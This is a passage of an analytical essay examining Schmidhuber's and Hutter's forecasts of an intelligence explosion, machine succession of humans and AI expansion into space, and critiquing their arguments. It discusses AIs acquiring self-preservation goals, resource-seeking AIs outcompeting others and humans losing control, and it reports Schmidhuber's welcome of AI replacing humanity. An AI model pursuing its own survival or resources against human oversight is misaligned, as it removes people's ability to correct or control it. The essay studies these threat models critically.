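He marked universal AI theory with a question mark because he could not know whether later generations would count it as a milestone. The formula's next dates are 2030, 2035 and the middle of 2037. Taken literally, it puts infinitely many breakthroughs in 2039.

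### How much the pattern can prove

Schmidhuber allows an error of about 10 per cent on each date. If he means 10 per cent of the distance to 2040, the margin for the earliest entry is about 4,000 years, and the ancient entries barely constrain when the series ends. Moving the Omega point to 2140 would shift every date up to and including AD 760 by less than the permitted error. The year 2040 therefore depends on the last few entries, and some of those fit badly. By his own dating, the Reformation came about 524 years before 2040, while the formula requires 640, an error of 18 per cent. The Web came 50 years before 2040 instead of 40, an error of 25 per cent. Dating the Web's revolution to its spread around 2000 would fix this, but with that much freedom almost any century would have a suitable event.

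Schmidhuber himself raised deeper doubts. He was born in 1963, should not expect to live long past 2040 and is "very interested in witnessing the Omega point", so he may have picked out the events that suit his wishes. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on Western printing in 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. By the same reasoning, this historian would have expected history to converge around 1540.

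His other doubt is whether the apparent acceleration of history is a by-product of memory. People and history books may give as much space to the period between four and eight lifetimes ago as to the period between two and four. In a textbook with one chapter for each such period, great events would seem to come faster and faster towards the reader's own day, whenever the reader lived, even if important things had always happened at the same rate. Schmidhuber (2012) repeats the question in the abstract of his update.

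In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), Schmidhuber extends the pattern back to the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and again arrives at about 2040, though perhaps only "human-dominated history" will end then. This version divides the time by four at each step, and the first division gives 3.45 billion years, close to his date for the origin of life. Human memory cannot explain that match, because geologists date the origin of life from rocks. However, Schmidhuber still chose to count the first living cell as a milestone and not the formation of the Sun. He also chose the ratio, which was two in the earlier series.

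His near-term predictions are easier to check. In 2006 he expected the next radical change by 2015, when some computers would match the brain in raw computing power. He assumed that computers became about a thousand times faster every decade. In his 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he put the rate at tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold per decade. Over thirty years, this change lowers the total speedup from a billionfold to a millionfold. His hardware forecasts moved later accordingly. In 2006 he expected individual machines to approach the combined power of all human brains between 2030 and 2040. In 2017 he expected cheap networks the size of a single human cortex, the brain's outer layer, in about 25 years, and cheap computers with the power of all human brains a few decades after that. He still placed the Omega point at 2040.

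Whether a radical change came by 2015 depends on what counts as one. That year Google began using LSTM, a neural network with a long memory from Schmidhuber's laboratories, to recognise speech on its phones. Large language models followed a few years later, closer to the long series' date of 2020. Apart from the computing power, Schmidhuber did not specify in his 2006 paper what would have to happen, so a supporter could later claim either development as a success.

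The hardware trend doesn't single out 2040 either. Schmidhuber puts the physical limit for a kilogram of computing material at more than 10²⁰ times the combined power of all human brains. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, computers would need another century after matching all human brains to reach that limit. His Omega point is best read as a guess about when humans will stop setting the pace of history, and the evidence for the date is weak. His views on what happens afterwards would be much the same if the date were 2100.

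### What becomes of humans

Schmidhuber does not expect humans to become obsolete soon. In a November 2024 talk for the Spanish bank BBVA, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the near-term future would be "super-human centered" but that in the long run humans would not be able to follow (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*). He is relaxed about jobs. He told the consulting firm BCG in 2017 that countries with many robots per head, such as Japan, Germany and Korea, had low unemployment, and that it was easy to predict which jobs would disappear but hard to predict which new ones people would create. This record comes from machines that could do only some of what people do. In the long run he expects AIs to be cleverer than people in every respect that matters, and we can't infer from the record whether new jobs for humans would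 still appear then.

In Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicted that an AI as clever as a small animal would come within a few years, followed by one at the level of a monkey and, soon afterwards, one at the level of a human. Many curious AIs that invent their own goals would then improve themselves until they reached the limits of physics and of what any computer can compute. Self-replicating robot factories would spread through the asteroid belt and transform the solar system. They would cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reported that he told a United Nations meeting that the expansion would start this century and that the AI civilisation would "set its own goals".

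Schmidhuber thinks humans cannot take part in the expansion into space because they live too briefly and space is hostile to them. He observes that science-fiction writers had to invent warp drives so that their human heroes could cross the galaxy within a lifetime. An AI doesn't need them because it can travel as a radio signal once there is a receiver at the destination, even if the journey takes thousands of years. Hutter has also considered machines that expand outward in this way.

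Schmidhuber expects a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting utility functions, which will compete and cooperate in quickly changing ecologies without any single AI ruling the rest. Some people hope to join them by having their brains scanned and running as software. He considers this physically possible, but he thinks an uploaded mind would have to "change beyond recognition" to compete.

All this amounts to machines succeeding humans on the largest possible scale, but it is less clear that humans would become obsolete. That would also require that they stop mattering to how the Earth is run, and Schmidhuber says little about the Earth. According to the description of a 2023 podcast, *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber - Father of AI on Its Dangers*, he sees humankind as a possible stepping stone to spacefaring machine life that may have little interest in us. Such machines would control almost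 all the energy and matter in the solar system. Humans could keep governing the Earth only as long as the machines wanted nothing there or chose to leave it alone. Several of his arguments are meant to show that this would be the case.

### Most of the resources are in space

Schmidhuber repeatedly argues that most resources are in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and suitably designed robots can work in space far more easily than people can. He concludes that machines that need energy and materials will go there, and will have no reason to fight humans over the Earth's thin layer of air, water and soil.

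Schmidhuber is right about the sunlight, but his conclusion also depends on an agent with access to a large supply leaving a small one alone. A mining company that opens a larger pit abroad doesn't usually close its smaller one while it is still profitable. An agent that wants as much as possible will take both supplies, unless the smaller one takes more effort to obtain than it is worth.

Expansion into space also has to start on Earth. Before any robot factory can work in the asteroid belt, somebody has to build rockets, power stations and chip plants here, with the Earth's metals and energy. During that time humans and machines would need the same resources in the same place. Schmidhuber's argument applies to machines already established in space, but humans would first have to get through the period before that.

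A further difficulty is that machines could later block the Earth's sunlight with the collectors they build to catch the Sun's energy. Schmidhuber told the United Nations meeting that most of this energy would not go on escaping as it does now. To spare the Earth, the machines would have to give up less than a billionth of the total. An AI that cared about humans even slightly could easily do this, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to, so the small size of the sacrifice doesn't show that the machines would make it.

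Schmidhuber thinks that some AIs would want to protect life out of curiosity. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, an interview recorded earlier and released in January 2025, he argues that superintelligent AI scientists will want to do so because they will be fascinated by their own origins. In Scientific American he had added a condition, that AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it".

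The condition follows from Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, in which a curious agent earns reward whenever its predictions of the world improve. A pattern it has not yet learned is interesting, and one it has learned completely is boring. Curious AIs would therefore protect life only until they had nothing more to learn from it. Life on Earth, including human culture, might keep them busy for a very long time, but he gives no estimate. A scientist can also satisfy an interest in a species by keeping a small population or good records, and may learn most from experiments that the animals would never have agreed to.

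### Frogs, politicians and ants

When BCG asked whether superintelligence might be dangerous, Schmidhuber answered that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they share goals and can therefore cooperate or compete. Politicians are mostly interested in other politicians, he said, and frogs in other frogs. Superintelligent AIs will likewise be interested in each other and not much in humans. He compared this with our attitude to ants. We are more intelligent than ants but don't set out to kill them, and he estimated that all ants together weigh about as much as all humans.

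The argument is a reason to doubt that AIs would hunt people down out of hatred. But builders destroy every ant nest on a building site without hating ants. Even if his figure for the total weight of all ants is right, it doesn't make any particular nest safer. Ants are also a favourable example. They are small, breed quickly and live on very little, so a city leaves plenty of room for them. Humans need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures over large areas. Large animals with similar needs have fared much worse than ants alongside humans, a more intelligent species that mostly took no interest in them.

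Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made this objection in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast. If AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". Soares and Schmidhuber both start from the premise that advanced AIs may be indifferent to humans, but they draw opposite conclusions. Schmidhuber's conclusion follows only if the AIs' projects leave the Earth largely as it is, so it depends on the argument about space.

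AIs are also unlikely to be indifferent to us at first. Schmidhuber says that beings pay attention to potential competitors. In the early years humans would own the power stations and chip factories, and could switch machines off or build new AIs with other goals, so by his own rule they would be among the beings that most deserved an AI's attention. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, warns of such a conflict between humans and AIs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's concern that technology companies are creating machines with their own "preservation goals". Schmidhuber could hardly object to the premise that machines will have such goals, because in his account of AI ecologies every AI continually tries to survive, and his robots already learn to return to the charging station before the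 battery runs out.

He would presumably reply that human power over machines will not last long, and that AIs will soon be more important rivals to each other than humans are to them. That may well be true, but a short period is enough to do permanent harm. Rivalry among AIs doesn't protect humans either, since AIs preoccupied with fighting each other could still harm bystanders.

### Useful products and hydrogen bombs

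Some of Schmidhuber's reassurances concern the present. He says most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. According to the 2023 podcast description, he also argues that commercial incentives push AI in a beneficial direction, because companies have to sell products that customers like. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* he says that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. He concludes that a few large companies will not control AI for long, and that everyone will own cheap and transparent AI that improves their lives.

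These are reasonable points about AI as a tool. If prices fall as he expects, there may be less danger of a handful of firms using AI against everyone else. But his forecast is about AIs that are no longer tools and that set their own goals. Customers can refuse to buy an assistant that behaves badly now, but they would find it much harder to judge how the same system will behave once it can act without them. Schmidhuber doesn't explain why AIs that were friendly as products should stay friendly once they set their own goals.

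In 2023, prominent researchers and company heads warned that AI might cause human extinction. Schmidhuber answered them in an interview with the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos* ("Compared with the hydrogen bomb, AI is more than harmless"). He said that hydrogen bombs are more than sixty years old and that there are still enough of them to wipe out civilisation within two hours, without AI. He suspected that some of the people suddenly repeating very old arguments about the dangers of AI only wanted attention.

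As a ranking of dangers in 2023, this is hard to dispute, since no AI system of that year could have ended civilisation in an afternoon. But Schmidhuber was careful to compare the bombs with the AI of the time, and the warning was mostly about later systems, which he expects to be far more intelligent than any human. The danger from nuclear weapons also doesn't reduce the danger from AI, and a hostile or careless AI would be a greater threat in a world full of nuclear weapons than in a world without them. The comparison is more useful as an argument about priorities. Governments have limited attention, and they could reduce the number of warheads now, whereas nobody yet knows what would make a superintelligence safe. Schmidhuber's remark about attention-seekers has no bearing on whether their arguments are correct.

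### Can anyone guarantee friendly AI?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the singularity, to which Hutter and Schmidhuber both replied. In his reply, *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), Schmidhuber complained that many philosophers and futurists did not know how far research on self-improving AI had come. He also argued that nobody can hope to guarantee friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in the interests of humans. He had made the same argument in 2011, in answers to a questionnaire on the risks of AI.

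Schmidhuber starts from designs such as the Gödel machine, which work with any utility function. He argues that once somebody publishes a practical design, many people will use it and give their machines different goals, some of which will conflict with human interests. The machines will then compete for physical resources, and those whose goals best help them multiply will become dominant, whatever their designers intended. In his view, the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good, since only survivors can promote their values.

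The claim that nobody can guarantee that every AI will be friendly is convincing if the design is cheap and public. If it required one of today's largest data centres, only a few organisations could run it, and governments could watch them. Schmidhuber's price estimates imply that this barrier would last only about a decade, but that might be long enough for the first machines to affect what later ones can do.

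Schmidhuber considers it unrealistic that one AI could dominate all others. If he is wrong, and the first superintelligent machine could prevent people from building rivals, nearly everything would depend on its utility function. Since a Gödel machine would normally keep that function, getting it right would have a lasting effect. The case against friendly AI thus depends on his belief that there will be many competing AIs, which he supports with an analogy to ecology rather than a proof.

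Schmidhuber's argument shows that, with many AIs, better methods for giving machines a goal would not be sufficient, but it doesn't show that work on them is pointless. Engineers calculate the loads on a bridge even though nobody can guarantee that no bridge will ever collapse. Better methods would let the people who want friendly AI get it, and this could change how many dangerous machines there are and how soon they appear.

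Schmidhuber's remark about survivors may be a prediction that whoever is left will call their own values good, or a claim that the survivors' values are good because they survived. His wording fits the prediction better. The prediction is plausible, but it gives humans no comfort, since they might not be among the survivors, and it is not a reason to approve of the outcome. Few people would accept the second claim in other cases. If an army exterminated its neighbours and then praised itself in all the remaining history books, most of us would still think it had done wrong.

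The 2012 argument also weakens his reassurances. If people can give AIs any goals, he cannot know that the AIs will prefer space to the Earth or be fascinated by life. At most he can say this about the majority, and in Scientific American he does write that "most" will be more interested in space. But among millions of AIs, a minority that wants the Earth would be enough to endanger humans. Competition makes this worse, because an AI that spares the Earth's metals and energy out of kindness gives an advantage to a rival that takes them. That advantage would be negligible once machines have the resources of the whole solar system, but it could be decisive while everyone is still on the Earth. By his own reasoning, nobody can control what AIs want once everyone has the cheap AI he looks forward to.

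### Does he welcome succession?

Schmidhuber predicts that AI will succeed humans, and he accepts it. In Scientific American he writes that humans will play no significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK." He asks readers not to see humans as the "crown of creation", but as an important step, though not the last, on the universe's path towards higher complexity. He compares the coming step with the origin of life.

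He goes further in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, also from 2017, where he says that he has been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him. He says humans will lose their place at the summit of creation, and he doubts that keeping it would be desirable. He thinks people should be "delighted" to belong to such a process, and he calls the colonisation of the Milky Way by machines "amazing and wonderful and exciting". He is not worried, and he believes that nobody else has reason to be. His position in 2017 was successionist, because he welcomed the replacement of humans rather than merely accepting it.

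Schmidhuber welcomes a future in which machines do the important things and humans live on, unimportant and unharmed. He does not express a wish for people to die in any of these texts, and most of his reassurances are attempts to show that they need not. His critics mainly doubt that we can count on humans surviving unharmed.

His recent statements are somewhat gentler. In the interview that Machine Learning Street Talk released in 2025, he puts more weight on AIs that protect life. Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking* (2026) quotes him at a May 2026 conference in Rovinj, Croatia, as suggesting that humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence and not its final stage. It summarizes his message as being that AI does not necessarily mean the end of humanity. He also said that AI dominates the digital world but has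 not yet conquered the physical one. An admiring report in a marketing magazine is weaker evidence than his own essay, and he still forecasts self-replicating machines and ever shorter intervals between the great steps.

Schmidhuber welcomes succession by machines because, in his view, it makes the universe more complex. He told the United Nations meeting that the universe "wants" to take this step, and that it is a privilege to witness its beginning and contribute to it. Taken literally, this is false, because a universe has no wishes. Nor would a long trend towards complexity show that more complexity is better, since a cancer can be more complex than the tissue it replaces. Somebody who values human lives and friendships for their own sake will want to know what would be good about a galaxy full of machines, and who would benefit from it.

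Schmidhuber has part of an answer, because he thinks the successors would have feelings. In the Deutsche Telekom interview he says that robots get hungry when their batteries run low, that none of them want to feel pain, and that emotional intelligence is already part of the AI in his laboratory. If he is right, the galaxy would contain beings whose lives could go well or badly, and their happiness might count as much as ours. But such a robot's pain is a number that it learns to keep low, and Schmidhuber would still have to show that a machine with such a number feels anything.

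## Can intelligence explode at all, according to Hutter?

Schmidhuber takes for granted that machines will become far more intelligent than humans. In his 2012 paper, Hutter asks what this would mean and whether anyone would notice. He thinks a technological explosion may come this century. If it does, he thinks computing will certainly become enormously faster, but nothing will necessarily become enormously more intelligent. In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted Hutter and Schmidhuber among the four who wholeheartedly considered an intelligence explosion likely. That description fits Schmidhuber better than Hutter, who was confident only about speed.

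Hutter calls the doubling argument the most compelling reason to expect an explosion, and he adds another from the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. If AI causes a similar jump, the economy may double every month or even every week. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite growth, but he thinks a planet turned entirely into computers would come close enough. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that intelligent beings choose not to build more intelligent successors, though he doesn't consider this very likely either, because market forces are hard to resist. He compares society to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the engine power.

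Hutter pictures the result as a society of software minds in a virtual world. The first might be scanned human brains living in something like the online world Second Life. He calls the software minds "insiders" and biological humans who still think at the usual speed "outsiders".

### What outsiders would see

Hutter expects robots to build the computers on which the insiders live, following the insiders' designs. The insiders will produce better computers and robots at an ever faster pace, and humans will contribute less and less because they think too slowly. Soon humans will only be able to watch "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter". In his account, humans therefore become obsolete early, whether the insiders are more intelligent than humans or merely faster.

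What happens next depends on where the extra computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays the same while the computers become more efficient, until they reach the physical optimum, which Hutter calls computronium. If the insiders live a thousand times faster than we do, a human historian who needs a day to study one day of their history falls 999 of their days further behind each day. Hutter thinks outsiders could follow events inside for a while with slow-motion recordings, until even their recording equipment was too slow.

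The insiders could slow down to talk to humans, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. Attaching electronics to the brain would help for a time. But the electronic part would do more and more of the thinking, until the biological part was no longer needed and the person had in effect become an insider.

Hutter also argues from information theory that the more efficient a society's insiders become, the more their society may look like noise from outside. A society that wants to save memory will compress its data by removing every regularity that a shorter description could capture, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone who can't unpack them. Humans might end up measuring the society's temperature, as they would for any other physical process.

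This argument covers what the insiders store and send to each other, but not what they do to the rest of the world. Chalmers objected that even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside. If new medicines arrived every day, humans would know that something remarkable was happening, even if they couldn't follow how. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson praised the paper as the best response to Chalmers apart from his own, but doubted that understanding would become impossible at a definite point. Foragers found farming societies harder to understand the faster those societies changed, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but there was no sharp boundary in either case.

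Both objections are reasonable, but Hutter can accept them and keep his main point. Humans who received a year's worth of new medicines every day still couldn't tell whether the inventors were more intelligent than human chemists or only several hundred times as fast.

### More computers instead of better ones

In an outward explosion, the computers don't improve, but the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. Hutter calls this a threat. Outsiders would soon have to compete with the insiders for resources, and being less capable, they could probably only flee. Eventually fleeing would fail too, because only the speed of light limits how fast the computers can spread. The expansion would destroy the outsiders or convert them into insiders. Hutter would not count conversion as death, because he is confident that a scan of a human mind, running as software, would still be the same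 conscious person.

Steady doubling would also give little warning. A computer weighing one kilogram would have to double about 82 times to use up the mass of the Earth, and ten doublings before the end, 99.9 per cent of the planet would still be untouched. Growth would slow only after the Earth was gone, because a sphere that expands at the speed of light has only eight times the volume when its age doubles.

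Hanson's main objection concerns this scenario. Farmers quickly took land from foragers because farming needs land. Industry needs much less, so farms have survived many doublings of the industrial economy. Hanson asks why AIs should quickly displace older uses of land if land isn't central to their economy either.

The comparison has a weakness, because industry kept the farms to feed its workers, and software minds would not need food. Hanson also measures time in doublings of the economy. If the new economy doubles every month, as he has suggested it might, fifty doublings would take only about four years. A commenter on Hanson's post calculated that if the number of AIs doubled every year, they would outnumber humans by about 100,000 to one after fifty years. The market would then serve their wants, and they might want a colder planet, where electronics last longer, and an atmosphere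 without oxygen, which corrodes metal. Another reader pointed out that solar panels don't need fertile soil, so AIs might leave good farmland alone as a nature reserve.

Hutter leaves open whether the explosion will be outward. Computers are becoming both faster and more numerous, and he expects external constraints to decide the balance between the two. He notes that people have recently turned to exploring virtual worlds, partly because the only places left for physical expansion are the deep sea and space, which are expensive. Expansion, he writes, usually follows the path of least resistance. Schmidhuber finds it reassuring that most resources are in space, but by Hutter's rule, machines built on Earth would start with the Earth's resources because those are the easiest to reach.

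### What insiders would notice

Hutter argues that the insiders might not notice an explosion either. If engineers moved an entire virtual world, including its inhabitants, to hardware twice as fast, a conversation that used to take an hour would take half an hour by an outside clock. But the inhabitants' thoughts, clocks and sun would all speed up equally, so the conversation would still take an hour for them, and they would be no cleverer than before. They could detect the change only if they could see the outside world, where everything would seem to happen at half speed.

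If the virtual world sped up as in the doubling argument, an infinite subjective future would fit into four calendar years, and from inside, the outside world would seem to slow to a stop. Hutter describes this as the reverse of a fall into a black hole. An astronaut falling in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own clock, while a distant observer would wait forever to see them disappear.

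The extra computing power could also go to only some parts of the virtual world, with different results:

| What receives the extra computing power | Effect on the insiders |
|---|---|
| The whole virtual world, evenly | No change that they can detect from inside |
| Additional inhabitants | Nobody's own intelligence explodes, but the society may invent things faster |
| The surroundings only | More information for each decision, but less thought |
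| The inhabitants' minds only | More thought for each decision, but less new information |

The last case looks most like a gain in intelligence. A chess player with an hour for every move usually plays better than one with a minute. But Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. A doctor with a single blood test result, for example, won't learn much by thinking about it for a year. Additional inhabitants might make a society more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter is unsure how large this effect is, because he sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality.

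Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power doesn't grow at all, even if the insiders keep improving their algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and it contradicts the view that machines could cause an explosion merely by rewriting their software.

Chalmers agreed that a perfectly even speed-up might be undetectable, but he thought a real one would be uneven. Some processes in the virtual world would probably not have sped up, and better algorithms would produce differences in the quality of thinking that insiders could see. Hutter calls his scenarios caricatures and expects a real virtual world to contain faster and slower minds of many kinds. This supports Chalmers's objection, because a slow insider living beside a fast one could detect the speed-up by comparison, which Hutter's argument has to rule out. Hutter has shown that insiders could miss an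 explosion in a special case, but not that this is likely.

They also differ on how much the distinction between speed and intelligence matters. Hutter thinks the boundary is hard to draw, because it is unclear whether a program that gives the same answers as another in less time is more intelligent. Chalmers would separate faster hardware from better algorithms and let people stipulate which counts. He believes speed alone might be nearly enough. He estimates that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of brilliant Manhattan Project scientists achieved in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

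The example is less convincing than it looks. The Manhattan Project had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium for its bombs, and faster thinking could not have built those plants in a second. A mind that thinks much faster than its surroundings change spends most of its time waiting for them, as in the last row of the table.

### Does intelligence have a ceiling?

On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter writes that, at face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, because a quantity with a maximum can't keep growing.

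Hutter starts with simple worlds. In a world containing only games of noughts and crosses, a player that never lost and took every chance to win would be as intelligent as anything could be, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game. He treats this as impossible in practice, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

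Suppose that perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and that at time *t* the best available program has an intelligence of *t*. Progress is then steady and stops at 1. But we could also measure the same programs on a different scale:

$$I' = \frac{1}{1-I}$$

Here *I* is a program's intelligence on the first scale and *I*′ its intelligence on the second.

| Time *t* | First scale, *I* | Second scale, 1/(1 − *I*) |
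|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The second scale goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, although the programs and their ranking are the same. This is mathematically a singularity, but Hutter doubts that intelligence really explodes. He finds the first scale more natural, because a program that has gained 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent.

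A choice of scale therefore can't prove that intelligence explodes or that it doesn't. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and doubles every year forever, it grows without limit, but if we record 1 − 1/*x* instead, the figures stay below 1. So a maximum score for universal intelligence is weak evidence against an explosion.

The practical value of a higher score depends on the consequences of mistakes. If *I* is the share of tasks that an agent completes without a mistake, an agent at 0.99 makes one mistake in every 100 tasks on average, and an agent at 0.999 makes one in every 1,000. The second scale then gives the average number of tasks per mistake. The agent at 0.999 is ten times as good for the operator of a nuclear power station, but the two are almost equally useful to somebody who can easily correct mistakes.

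Hutter makes a similar point about competition. In a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or who gets to transform the universe, just as a fraction of a second may decide a winner-take-all race. He admits that the analogy is weak.

It also matters how close to the maximum humans already are. If they are near it, machines with vast computing power might be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. Hutter doubts that humans are that close, because they are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that speed does not explain, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with us. He doesn't rule it out, though, since behaviour once called irrational has often turned out to make sense for the right goal. Leike later showed that an agent's score depends on the choice of universal computer, so there is no single answer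 to how far below the maximum humans are.

The ceiling also limits the explosion in Chalmers's argument, which assumes that each generation of machines surpasses the last by at least a fixed amount. If the scale ends at 1 and each step is at least 0.01, there can be at most 100 steps. That may be enough for Chalmers, whose conclusion requires only machines as far above the most intelligent humans as humans are above mice. He would find it extremely surprising if evolution had already come close to the limit.

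### Would the growth last?

Hutter mostly assumes that nothing stops the growth, because he wants to know what an explosion would be like. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the idea of an explosion fails because of this kind of assumption. The paper criticizes Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, not Hutter, but Hutter adopted most of Chalmers's conclusions without repeating the arguments for them, so he depends on those arguments too.

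Thorstad considers the claim that growth will keep accelerating extraordinary and in need of extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Chalmers argued that growth in intelligence would sustain itself because more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. He pointed out that Alan Turing, whose abilities were not so far above the average, designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence of how intelligence would grow after many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the gap between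 Turing and an average designer was small. Chalmers had been mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries, including Hutter's, focused on this step of the argument.

The history of computer chips supports Thorstad. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and manufacturers kept improving chips at the old rate only by spending far more on research. New factories also cost billions of dollars. Manufacturers face physical limits too, because chips with more transistors need more power and may overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

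These obstacles are especially serious for Hutter's default scenario, in which computing resources grow hyperbolically, fast enough to become infinite at a definite date. He thinks an explosion without more computing power is implausible, so a lasting slowdown in hardware would remove the condition he regards as necessary. It would reduce the threat to outsiders less, because an outward explosion requires only more computers of the existing kind.

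Thorstad's last doubt again concerns the problem of scale. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold in the fifty years to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

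However, the evidence from chess and Go relies on Elo ratings, and the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and with a lead of 800 points the ratio is a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises steadily, this ratio therefore grows exponentially against a fixed opponent, which makes it the kind of measure Thorstad invites his critics to name. By Hutter's reasoning, though, neither exponential growth in the ratio nor linear growth in the ratings proves whether there has been an explosion.

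*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay by a specialist in Hutter's theory, also describes progress as fairly gradual. According to the essay, machine self-improvement so far looks more like faster software engineering than like a program rewriting itself.

Thorstad thinks slower growth would make an AI catastrophe less likely. If no machine becomes vastly more intelligent within days or months, rivals have time to compete for power and people to react. This is a strong argument against the fear that a single AI will suddenly take over the world, but Hutter's prediction that humans will lose control doesn't depend on a sudden leap or a single dominant machine.

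### Who sets the goals?

Hutter expects people to try out many different goals when they build AIs or modify their own uploaded minds. "But ultimately we will lose control," he writes, because the AIs will build further AIs and the process will acquire its own dynamic. He thinks part of the result is predictable without knowing the original goals. The insiders will compete for computing resources, and those who want such resources will be better at getting them. They will spread while the others perish, until nearly everyone wants to acquire as much as possible.

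Suppose that one AI in a hundred seeks resources and that such AIs double in number every month, while the number of other AIs stays at 99. After seven months the resource-seekers are in the majority, by 128 to 99. After twenty months they outnumber the rest by more than 10,000 to one, and the intentions of the original designers hardly matter. Such AIs would be hostile or peaceful depending on which benefited them more, much as trade has largely replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. Hutter expects this world to be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants, since the winners will enjoy the struggle and the losers will hate it.

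Schmidhuber used similar reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee friendly AI. Hutter's version has a gap, because an AI can acquire resources without wanting them for their own sake. An AI that cared about humans could gather computing power just as eagerly in order to protect them later. Competition would then favour AIs that are good at acquiring resources, whatever their final goals, and would count against kindness only where it left an AI with fewer resources.

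Hanson had proposed that humans protect themselves with contracts, as an older generation pays a younger one for continued loyalty. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer, or that far more powerful machines would have much reason to respect human law. He drew on the history of indigenous peoples facing invaders to suggest that even beings with similar values may not respect each other's laws. He concluded that giving the machines suitable values from the start would be crucial, but Hutter expects competition to undo those values.

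Hutter allows that a powerful world government might suppress the competition, or that the virtual world might contain only a single mind. Such worlds could be more peaceful, but the government might have to abolish privacy and severely restrict freedom, and he doesn't pursue these possibilities.

Another commentator, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed a temporary version, an "AI Nanny" that would stop people from building more advanced AI until they understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI before the nanny was ready. He thought an enormous worldwide effort might avoid this, but doubted it was feasible.

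### Cheap copies

Some consequences would come long before any explosion. Unless copyright law or technical protection prevents it, copying a software mind will be as easy as copying any other file. People will also be able to modify the copies, so Hutter expects a much greater diversity of minds, including specialists for particular jobs and minds that run at different speeds.

He also expects life to become less valuable. He argues that people value a life partly because replacing one takes so much effort, and partly because evolution favoured creatures that valued their own. Cheap machines lowered the value of physical labour, and each step from handwriting to printing to electronic files lowered the value of the same information. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once they can get the same research from a digital copy of him almost for free. A person with a backup from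 yesterday might take part in a deadly sport and risk losing only a day. Laws against experiments on software minds may never emerge, and Hutter suggests that it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill such minds if they are abundant or have backups.

This is plausible as a prediction of how people will behave. The ethical suggestion is much weaker, because it confuses the price of a life with its worth. A mind deleted without a backup loses everything, however cheaply a company could produce another. A backup limits the loss, but it doesn't help a copy that suffers in an experiment. The problem is worse if Hutter is right that any sufficiently intelligent software is conscious, because cheap copying could then produce billions of conscious beings whom no law protects.

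### Has Hutter changed his position?

Hutter ended the 2012 paper without saying which of these futures he would want. He thought that what is desirable is subjective, and he wondered how much choice people have if nobody can beat evolutionary forces. He asked whether diversity, friendly AI and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it might be universal values. Machines could satisfy the last of these without any humans.

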